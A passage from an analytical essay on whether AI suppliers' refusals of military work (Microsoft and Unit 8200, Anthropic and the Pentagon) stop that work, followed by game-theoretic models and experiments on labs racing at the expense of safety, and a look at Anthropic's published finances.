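Nine days later, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review, noting that its standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. In September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's account, and that the company had therefore disabled some of the Israeli defense ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft had promised not to read its customers' files, so it relied on its own business records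 and on what journalists had learned from outside sources. A supplier that keeps such promises may not learn of a use it should refuse until someone else reports it.

Unit 8200 had probably moved the data by then. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes the Guardian's finding that the unit appeared to have moved the calls out of a Dutch data center within days of the first article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian's questions, so the destination and any terms a new supplier set remain unconfirmed.

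If the sources were right, the unit went little or no time without storage, because it left before Microsoft cut off its access. That would be unsurprising, since storage is about as easy to replace as ordinary web hosting. The AI services may have been harder to replace, but there is no public account of what happened to them. Smith gave no figure for the lost revenue, but it was probably small, because Microsoft kept the rest of its business with the ministry.

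### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Its Claude models were the first from a frontier lab on the government's classified networks, where the military used them for intelligence analysis and operational planning, partly through Palantir's Maven. The contract did not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved.

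In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of the renamed Department of War, ordered that its AI contracts permit "any lawful use". That month US forces also captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and Anthropic asked Palantir whether Claude had been used in the operation. Anthropic called the question routine, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, took it as a threat. In March, Fortune (2026) reported Michael's comments on a podcast, where he said he had worried that the software might refuse to work in the next fight. The Pentagon's leadership then realized how much it depended on one provider "without another alternative".

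Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept his wording. Amodei refused the day before the deadline, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He argued that current models are not reliable enough to run weapons without human involvement. On surveillance, he pointed out that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. A promise to stay within the law would not prevent such surveillance, because buying the records is legal.

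OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, one day after the refusal. In *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*, the Pentagon later named eight suppliers for its classified networks, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX.

The Pentagon signed contracts with substitute suppliers much faster than it installed their models. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another is simple (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*), but Maven also contained prompts and workflows that developers had built with Anthropic's tools. In March the military was still using Claude in its campaign in Iran. On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved, and that all the Maven work had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off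 Anthropic by October*). Citing the BBC, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, later than its target of the end of August.

The switch therefore took just over seven months, but the military was never without a model. In March, Amodei offered in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost, with help from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the transition required. He did not want to deprive soldiers of their tools in the middle of a war. The offer also made Anthropic's refusal much less disruptive for the military than an abrupt halt would have been.

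It is harder to judge whether the replacements are as good. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster, but he had a strong incentive to praise the switch. Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official attributed this mostly to features the government systems lacked, such as the ability to build AI agents, so the comparison doesn't show which model is better.

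Anthropic also lost business beyond the contract. President Trump announced its removal from all federal systems, and, according to McNamee, defense technology companies dropped Claude. Hegseth had declared that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, but Amodei wrote that the formal letter covered only the use of Claude in Pentagon work and left the vast majority of customers unaffected.

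### What the rivals agreed to

The Pentagon turned to OpenAI after Anthropic refused its terms, but OpenAI also set limits. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) permits "all lawful purposes" but lists three uses that OpenAI will not support: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI keeps control of its safety software, runs its models only in the cloud, and has its own security-cleared staff involved. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which a cloud-only service can't provide.

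OpenAI says its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. That is true of the technical controls if they work as described. The contract's wording on weapons is weaker, because it forbids AI from independently directing weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says later changes to those rules would not loosen the contract. But the published clause on human control refers to law and policy without fixing a date, so the two sides could disagree about it.

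The Pentagon made concessions on surveillance to Anthropic's rival. On March 2 the two added language that bars deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. Amodei had given the use of such data as an example of a legal practice that worried him. The Pentagon also confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave some room for interpretation, but the rival had obtained part of what Anthropic wanted within four days of Anthropic's refusal.

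Google's reported terms give the buyer more freedom than OpenAI's. CGTN (2026), relaying a report by The Information, quotes a clause under which Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The contract gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. It also requires Google to help adjust its safety settings when the government asks, whereas OpenAI kept full discretion over its own safety settings. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every lab, but they did not become a minimum.

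### A customer with the power to punish

If the freight company dislikes Alder's terms, it can only take its $50 million to Birch, but a government can also affect the supplier's dealings with other customers. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws that Congress wrote to protect federal systems from foreign adversaries. According to Quartz (2026), the Pentagon had never before used the label against an American company. It had also threatened to force Anthropic to remove its safeguards by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Amodei called the two threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

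One of the laws, from 2018, lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier after finding in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The agency can then bar its contractors from using that supplier in their work for the agency. The supplier normally gets a warning and a chance to respond first, but the agency can act immediately if it declares an urgent need.

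Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, with different results. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the first, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, but did not allow it to turn a contract dispute into a campaign against Anthropic's other business (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

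On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026). The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably doubt that Claude would work when needed. It rejected the claim that the government was punishing Anthropic for its opinions, finding that the government had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term.

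If that reasoning stands, a safety restriction can count as a security risk when the customer is the Pentagon. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not answered as of November 20, though Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely. In three major cases since 2018, the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

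This power also affects potential substitutes. Fortune noted that Google could tell its staff that refusing the Pentagon's wording carried significant legal and business risks. Fear of those risks can't be separated from an ordinary wish for the contract, but both make a second supplier more likely to agree. OpenAI told the government that it opposed the designation, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but both companies still took the work.

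A government can also line up substitute suppliers in advance. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, and the Pentagon now wants several suppliers so that none can lock it in. Anthropic's refusal forced a seven-month migration because Claude was the only model in place. If one of the eight new suppliers refuses a request next year, the Pentagon may only need to send the work to another.

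The Israeli defense ministry had no comparable power over Microsoft, an American company storing the data in the Netherlands. As far as anyone knows, the ministry moved its files as an ordinary customer would.

### Replacing the supplier and replacing the refused work

| Refusal | Who took over | How long it took | Limits on the new supplier's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | Palantir | Unclear | Unclear |
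| Microsoft, 2025 | Possibly Amazon | Days, for storage | Unknown |
| Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI, Google, xAI and others | One day for a first agreement, about seven months to remove Claude | Different for each company |

In a full replacement, the new supplier does everything the buyer wanted, including what the first supplier refused to do. Unit 8200's case would be an example if its stored calls went to Amazon and Amazon set no conditions. OpenAI replaced the Pentagon's first supplier on different terms, accepting broader language but keeping technical controls and adding limits on surveillance.

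Anthropic refused the Pentagon two uses of its models and was willing to continue all other work. The Pentagon then replaced it for that other work, which Anthropic had never considered too dangerous. It is unknown whether any supplier now provides the two uses Anthropic refused, because the contracts show only what the new suppliers may do, and the military's actual use of their models is mostly secret. OpenAI says that its models can't serve either purpose, and that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. So Anthropic lost nearly all its Pentagon business, but leakage of the activity it objected to could be anywhere from zero to complete.

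The Pentagon also accepted limits in this case. From July 2025 until early 2026, it used Claude under terms that ruled out the two disputed uses, and according to Amodei these limits had not held back its adoption of AI. It insisted on removing them only after it had become worried about depending on one supplier. Then, days after losing Anthropic, it agreed to new limits on surveillance with OpenAI. The Pentagon may never have wanted to do what those limits forbid, in which case they did not constrain it. But having just lost one supplier, it also had a reason to keep the next one happy, so Anthropic's refusal may have helped OpenAI get better terms.

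OpenAI had also held back from classified work earlier, and says this was because its safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic supplied the military during that time, and in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the blogger thezvi suggests that OpenAI was glad to leave that work to Anthropic. If so, Anthropic had acted as a substitute for OpenAI before its own refusal.

Google may have made a lasting refusal in February 2026, when it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. Tom's Hardware reports that it left after an internal ethics review. Two months later Google signed its classified agreement, so a company can refuse one project while accepting broad terms elsewhere. Prize contests usually have several entrants, so Google's exit may not have stopped work on the drones. None of these cases clearly shows a refusal that ended the work.

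### The refusals that nobody reports

Cases in which a refusal ended a project may be missing from the record because they make dull news. Some also leave no court filing, such as when an engineer talks a customer out of a bad idea. Suppose companies refuse 100 dangerous projects, and the buyers find another supplier for 50 and abandon the other 50. If journalists report 20 of the replacements and two of the abandoned projects, readers will see replacement in 91% of the reported cases, although the true rate was 50%.

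Some replacements are just as hard to see, because a small customer can switch models in an afternoon without telling anyone. Amodei wrote that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That is more than the face value of its Pentagon contract, but almost no one has looked into where those customers went. The public record could therefore overstate or understate how often buyers switch to another supplier, although abandoned projects are probably harder to find than replacements.

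It's also hard to know what would have happened without the refusals. The Pentagon had its own reasons to want several AI suppliers, so OpenAI and Google might well have joined its classified networks even if Anthropic had signed. In that case, the refusal only brought some contracts forward.

The three cases also involve only two buyers, the Pentagon and the Israeli defense ministry, and both were unusually rich and determined. A hospital or freight company that has to justify the expense might give up after one refusal, particularly if the next supplier charges more. The cases are good evidence that a determined military can replace a leading AI company, but they don't show how often ordinary customers look for another supplier.

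## Why rivals speed up when the danger is shared

The Pentagon could replace Anthropic because several other labs had models about as good. When labs are that close, each also has a reason to hurry. This is puzzling when the danger is shared, since a catastrophe would presumably ruin the lab that caused it along with everyone else. But in most of the models researchers have built of this situation, a lab's fear of losing to a rival can outweigh its fear of catastrophe. Researchers disagree about whether more competitors make the race more dangerous, and about whether one cautious lab makes the others more cautious.

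### Trading safety for a better chance of winning

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) was the first formal statement of the problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level, because the winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

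Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e, or "enmity", is how much the team minds losing. When e is 1, a rival's safe AI is as bad for the team as a disaster. µ measures how much skill matters. If µ is small, the teams are nearly equal in skill and the one that skips the most precautions will probably win.

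Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. (AI teams know what resources they have, but they may not know how hard the problem is.) All n teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cost comes in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n, because a disaster is now more likely by ε. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

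s × e / µ = 1/n, so s = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80%. A team in a crowded race has less to lose by reducing safety, because it probably wasn't going to win. If the enmity between the two teams were halved, so that each minded losing only half as much, they would take full precautions.

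The researchers also worked out what happens when teams know more. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and it cuts safety only as far as it must to keep the second team from trying to overtake it. Its safety level is its lead in capability divided by e, so a comfortable lead allows full safety and a narrow one allows almost none. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take most of the risks. With µ at 2 and e at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

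| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

It is safest for teams not to know how skilled any of them are, because they can't react to a close race if they don't know they are in one. More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill. Extra teams can then reduce the danger, because they make a weak and reckless team less likely to win.

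The top American labs look like the case in which everyone's capability is public. Their best public models were nearly level in the spring of 2026, and in this model of the race, a leader with so small a lead has almost no room for safety. The labs keep some models private, but it isn't clear that more secrecy would help. Emery-Xu points out in a later paper, *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, that rivals who can see each other's capabilities may also learn that they are far apart, and then compete less. In that paper's model, public information is less risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive, meaning roughly that a small edge settles who wins.

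### The price of one more month

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* make a single choice, so the model can't show how much faster they go. Gan's model follows three labs over time, through a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its compute to use to make models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three would have owned at the end.

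Gan measures the danger as a hazard, the chance of catastrophe per month given that none has happened yet. A hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to 12%, which means about an 11% chance of catastrophe. A month of delay lowers the total hazard by giving safety researchers time to learn things that make every later model less dangerous, but it also raises the total by adding a month of exposure to existing models. In Gan's baseline the learning has the larger effect, since a year of it cuts the later hazard to about 36% of what it would have been.

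Let V be the cumulative hazard that one more month of delay removes, after subtracting the extra exposure. V is large when labs are moving fast and shrinks as they slow down, so the question is when they stop finding another month worthwhile. The answer depends on four numbers:

- N is the number of labs, here 3.
- r is the monthly discount rate, here 0.25%. It measures how much less the labs value a profit that arrives a month later.
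- k is the sensitivity of the contest, here 0.075. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^k (here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718), so a one-year head start multiplies them by about 2.5.
- p is the prize's share of everything the labs will own at the end, here 0.5. The prize is the extra profit that goes to whoever wins the contest, and each lab keeps an equal part of the rest.

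If a rule sets one speed for all the labs, they all arrive later together and no lab's chance of winning changes. The only loss from delay is then r, so another month is worthwhile as long as V is at least 0.25%.

Now suppose that Alder, level with two rivals, thinks about arriving a month later on its own. It loses 0.25% to the wait. Its chance of winning also falls by 0.075 × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 1.7 percentage points. With these numbers the prize is worth one and a half times what Alder can expect to own at the end, so the lower chance costs it another 2.5%. The whole month costs 2.75% of its stake. In return, the industry's hazard falls by only V/3, because Alder runs one of three projects. That reduction protects all three labs, but Alder counts only the benefit to itself. It therefore waits only if V/3 is at least 2.75%, which means that V must be at least 8.25%. In general, a racing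 lab accepts another month only if

V ≥ Nr + k(N − 1)p = 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%

A racing lab therefore turns down a month of delay unless that delay removes 33 times as much hazard as the common rule would require. Most of the difference comes from the race for the prize. Alder's rivals lose whatever it gains by arriving early, so the race makes every lab hurry without making the industry any richer.

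### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Those thresholds lead to very different races in Gan's scenario:

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
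| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule nearly halts development. The labs still finish within six years because Gan assumes installed compute doubles every six months, so even a tiny share of it eventually becomes a large amount. A rule that allowed only a year's delay would leave nearly an even chance of catastrophe, instead of 6%.

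With no reward for arriving early, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, most of the way to the common rule's 6%. But the contest accounts for much less of that gap if the labs first start counting all the hazard that their own research adds. That change alone would cut the risk to 33%, and removing the contest afterward would close the remaining 39% of the original gap. Each cause makes the other worse, because a lab that ignores most of the danger it creates will also risk more for the reward of arriving early.

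Racing labs offset some of the benefit of extra safety work by speeding up. In Gan's model, when every lab must spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, racing labs raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only to 54%. Under a common rule, the same safety work lowers the risk to 4%.

### One lab slows down and the others don't have to

Gan also holds one lab to a lower research share and lets its two rivals choose their own. The last column gives the part of a common rule's risk reduction that the single lab achieves:

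| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk with one lab restrained | Risk with all three restrained | Part of the reduction achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

A fall from 75% to 57% is a large benefit from one company's decision. The rivals also slow down a little, but that explains little of the fall. By Gan's formulas, the risk would drop to about 61% even if both rivals kept going at full speed, because one of the three sources of danger would have almost stopped. This assumes that each lab adds a separate third of the danger. If most of the danger comes from whichever lab gets there first, Alder's withdrawal does much less good, because Birch will get there at nearly the same time as Alder would have.

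At a research share of 0.06%, the restrained lab would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would drop from one in three to about 1%. No lab would choose this for its own benefit, so if labs voluntarily promised to go at the common rule's speed, every signer would have a reason to break the promise.

Economists disagree about how rivals respond. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, who think that if one company convincingly commits to going slower, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, a small step back slows rivals only if the prize is large enough compared with what each lab keeps whether it wins or loses. With three labs, the prize must be more than three times that amount, and below that level the rivals speed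 up. Gan's baseline is exactly at the threshold, so rivals don't respond to a slight slowdown. They do slow down when one lab nearly stops, so the two models differ mainly on the modest restraint that a real company might be able to manage.

### Where the numbers come from

Gan describes the inputs as a scenario, not as estimates of real risk. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs would spend half their compute on research and chose k to produce that result. The 8.25% therefore shows how strong the reward for arriving early would have to be for labs to race that fast toward a 75% chance of ruin. It isn't evidence that the contest for AI leadership is that fierce.

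If racing carries a 25% risk, a lab will wait a month as long as doing so removes just 1.7% of the hazard. That threshold is about seven times the one set by the common rule, which would lower the risk from 25% to 4%. Labs still move faster than the industry as a whole would want, but the contest now explains less than half of the gap when Gan averages over both orders of removing the two causes.

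The calibration stops working when the full-speed risk is below about 12%, because impatience and the uncounted hazard are then enough to push labs past the assumed 50% even without a contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that put the median risk at 5% to 10%. The surveys were about AI in general, and a full-speed takeoff should be more dangerous, but many researchers may still think the risk is too low for Gan's headline numbers to apply.

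The calibration also fails if the takeoff takes less than about 13 months. The same danger is then concentrated in fewer months, so a lab avoids more exposure by hurrying through them. If Gan keeps k at 0.075 in that case, the labs race at the maximum, 95%. Anyone who favors slowing down has a worse problem if safety researchers learn nothing from the extra time, because delay then only adds exposure and even a common rule would not slow the labs.

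The model covers only the race. Revenue from customers doesn't count toward a lab's goal, so Alder can't lose the freight company's $50 million to Birch. Each lab also chooses one speed for the whole period and can't react when a rival pulls ahead. The model includes no foreign competitors. Adding customers would probably give labs more reason not to slow down, since the lab that slows would lose income as well as its chance of the prize.

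### Whether more competitors make it worse

In Gan's scenario, going from two labs to four raises the risk from 53% to 81%. Gan assumes that when all labs move at the same speed, the industry's total hazard depends on that speed and not on the number of labs, so each lab in a larger group is responsible for a smaller part of the hazard and ignores more of it. If each new lab instead adds its own full hazard, research shares can fall as labs join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

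*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the paper's model, the industry has a fixed pool of resources, and each firm divides its part between speed and safety. When the same pool is spread over more firms, a larger share of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and its arrival is more likely to end in disaster.

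In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. When there are few firms, it can also make the outcome safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety, but when there are many, it makes disaster more likely. A limit on chips could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded industry and increase it in a concentrated one.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches a different result. In its model, players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. Going from one player to two creates the danger, but adding more players makes everyone less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can last. If AI development has such a threshold, the number of labs may matter less than how reckless the worst one is. The models agree more about the effect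 of going from one developer to two than about going from three to four.

### A prize that isn't worth winning

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of competing firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms still race, although competition leaves so little for safety that AGI has negative expected value even for the winner.

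An invented example shows why rivals don't stop. Success is worth 100 to the first firm to build AGI and nothing to the others, and every firm loses 1,000 in a catastrophe. If Birch builds AGI alone, the chance of catastrophe is 15%, so its expected payoff is 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 1,000, or −65. But if Alder stays out, it still faces Birch's 15% risk, an expected loss of 150. If Alder joins, has an even chance of winning and adds nothing to the danger, its expected payoff is 0.85 × 50 − 150, or about −108. Alder therefore does better by joining, although both firms would prefer that nobody built AGI.

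Dziuda told UChicago News that for such firms, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Tan's *The Suicide Region* describes the United States and China in the same position. A shared catastrophe would be just as bad for a country that stayed out of the race, so it doesn't affect either country's decision, and both continue even though this leaves them worse off.

The argument resembles the claim that refusing makes no difference because someone else will do the work. Both fail if taking part adds much to the danger. In the example, Alder does better to stay out once its entry raises the chance of catastrophe from 15% to a little over 19%. An executive who believes a race is much more dangerous than a single project can't use this argument to justify joining the race.

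This reasoning explains how a lab's leaders can believe that AI may be catastrophic while spending billions on it and asking the government for rules that bind every lab, a combination that often looks like hypocrisy. Bueno de Mesquita says that companies may support such rules because common limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. A call for regulation is therefore weak evidence that a lab's leaders are selfless, but it isn't evidence that they are insincere.

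### Waiting for someone else to find out

Competition can also make firms too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that must each decide whether to release a possibly unsafe AI system now or later. A firm that waits can run informative but imperfect tests. A firm that releases early gets a larger share of the market and shows everyone whether its system is safe. If it isn't, the firm withdraws the system and pays for part of the harm.

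If the tests are perfect, an early release teaches nobody anything that the tests would not. Assuming that releasing early loses money on average, the two firms would earn more together by waiting. But each may release early to take customers from the other, and the temptation is stronger when their systems are similar. If Alder's system turns out to be safe, Birch's probably is too, so Birch would have been a serious competitor and Alder gains a lot by releasing first. This matters in practice because many AI systems share the same methods.

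Sometimes two outcomes are stable. Both firms wait or both rush, depending on what each expects the other to do. Choi and colleagues call the rush a race driven by "fear of missing out". In principle, this is the easiest kind of race to prevent, because neither firm wants to release early unless the other does.

If tests are poor and the systems are similar, each firm would rather let the other go first and learn from its experience. Both firms might hold back, or only one might release, even when the two would earn more if both released. As the chance that a system is unsafe rises, the firms go from rushing to waiting too long. When the danger is high enough, neither would release early, with or without a competitor.

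"Too long" here means too long to maximize the firms' joint profits. When the possible harm to society is large, Choi and colleagues find that it is usually best for nobody to release early, so some of this excessive caution may be welcome. The model also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does more damage. That is reasonable for a faulty chatbot or a self-driving car, but not for the freight company's agents if the engineers are right that nobody could shut them down, because nobody would then have another chance to learn after Birch's experiment.

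### People who played the race for money

These models assume that labs calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people played a simple version of the race. They recruited 471 people online; 340 finished, and the main analysis used 338. Each player ran an imaginary company against one rival. In every round, both chose between Safe, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved it one and a half. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so players never knew which round would be the last.

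If both players chose Safe, each got 1 point for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each got 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The player whose company was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe in any round could suffer a setback and lose everything from the game. The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round, and proportionally lower for one who had chosen it less often.

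Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in each of the other two. Competition needn't have made anyone reckless in the 10% group, because at that low risk two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 points each over nine rounds, compared with 59 for two who always chose Safe. The 56% in the 90% group is far more surprising, because two players who always chose Unsafe there could expect only about 7 points each.

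The prize rule partly explains this. Against a rival who chose Safe in all nine rounds, a player in the 90% group could win the full 100 points instead of half by choosing Unsafe just once, with only a 10% risk of losing them. A tiny lead was worth a lot, much as it is for the labs in Gan's model when k is high. If the rival reasons the same way, each has to take more risk to stay ahead.

Before the experiment, the researchers registered two predictions. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, and they expected people's attitudes to risk, measured with a separate gambling task, to predict their choices. Neither prediction came true. The researchers added the 10% group later, and the findings about rivals come from exploratory analyses that they ran after seeing the results.

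The clearest of those findings is that players followed their rivals. When both companies were at a typical position and a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of that player switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. Players who were further behind chose Unsafe more often if both companies had just chosen Safe, but the link was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out each player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were further behind chose it again slightly less often.

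Fernández Domingos and Han did not test the shared danger that drives Gan's model, because a setback in their experiment hurt only the reckless winner. Every player also had a rival, so nobody can tell from these data how often people would have chosen Unsafe without one. The experiment does make it more plausible that recklessness spreads between competitors, even among people with no special taste for risk. A company has directors, lawyers and billions of dollars at stake, and these could weaken or strengthen the habit of copying a rival.

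### Language models in the same game

A month later, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI models play the game. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54% of the time, close to the 56% for people, and three Gemini models from Google ranged from 73% to 83%. A model could come close to the human average and still play differently, since people used a wide variety of patterns and most of the models stuck to a few.

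The researchers also tested whether a model that plays the game understands it. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that was not one of the seven above. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff only 17% of the time. Stronger models would probably do better. Still, some of the small model's choices changed when the researchers replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with letters, so a model may choose Safe more because the word sounds good than because of any calculation.

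They also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither shows the steady rise that Gan's model might suggest. But adding players also changed the payoffs and the prompt's length, so this is not a fair test of whether more competitors make a race more dangerous.

Some models responded strongly to the danger in the game. For example, when the prompt didn't describe the company's executive, Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest. When the prompt described the executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, the models chose Unsafe between 50 and 98 percentage points more often, whereas the human players' measured attitudes to risk had almost no connection with how they played. With those prompts, the models were largely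 acting out the executive described to them, so their choices are very weak evidence of what real executives would do in a race.

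## How investment and revenue weaken a company's promise to stop

In the race models, labs hurry because they want the prize for arriving first. Real labs also have bills to pay, many from contracts signed years before the labs could know what they would be able to sell. Anthropic's bills are unusually easy to see because it published its finances in the autumn of 2026, as a company must before it sells shares to the American public.

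### From capital to chips to customers

A lab starts by raising money from investors who expect it to grow. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blog post about Anthropic's prospectus, puts the total raised before the share offering at $141 billion, with $131 billion of it still on hand. The offering on November 19 raised another $81 billion, the most on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Buyers paid $83 a share. Fortune reported that by December 4 the price was about 45% higher. People who pay that much expect profits far larger than Anthropic's present ones.

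The lab then has to reserve computing power long before it knows how much it will need. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic had taken on $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations by November 10, mostly for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The total in a slightly earlier filing excluded a further $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

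Anthropic's customers have promised it much less than it has promised its suppliers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) explains that Anthropic must pay much of what it owes them even if customers use its models very little. But about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had contracted to buy about $10.8 billion of future services. Anthropic now owes its suppliers about $83 for every dollar in those contracts. It has been offering discounts to customers who sign for several years, which would narrow the gap a little.

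So Anthropic has to sell more. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, an annual rate of about $68 billion, which is slightly less than the obligations due in the next 12 months. If the $451.6 billion includes those obligations, the rest averages about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. Anthropic told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". The surest way to do that is to offer models that customers prefer to a rival's. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to do this by using AI to build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. Using AI to build better AI is what the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* feared most.

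Amodei, who approved this plan, had described the problem in January. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes him calling AI "such a glittering prize" that it is very hard for civilization to put any restraints on it.

### What six months off would cost

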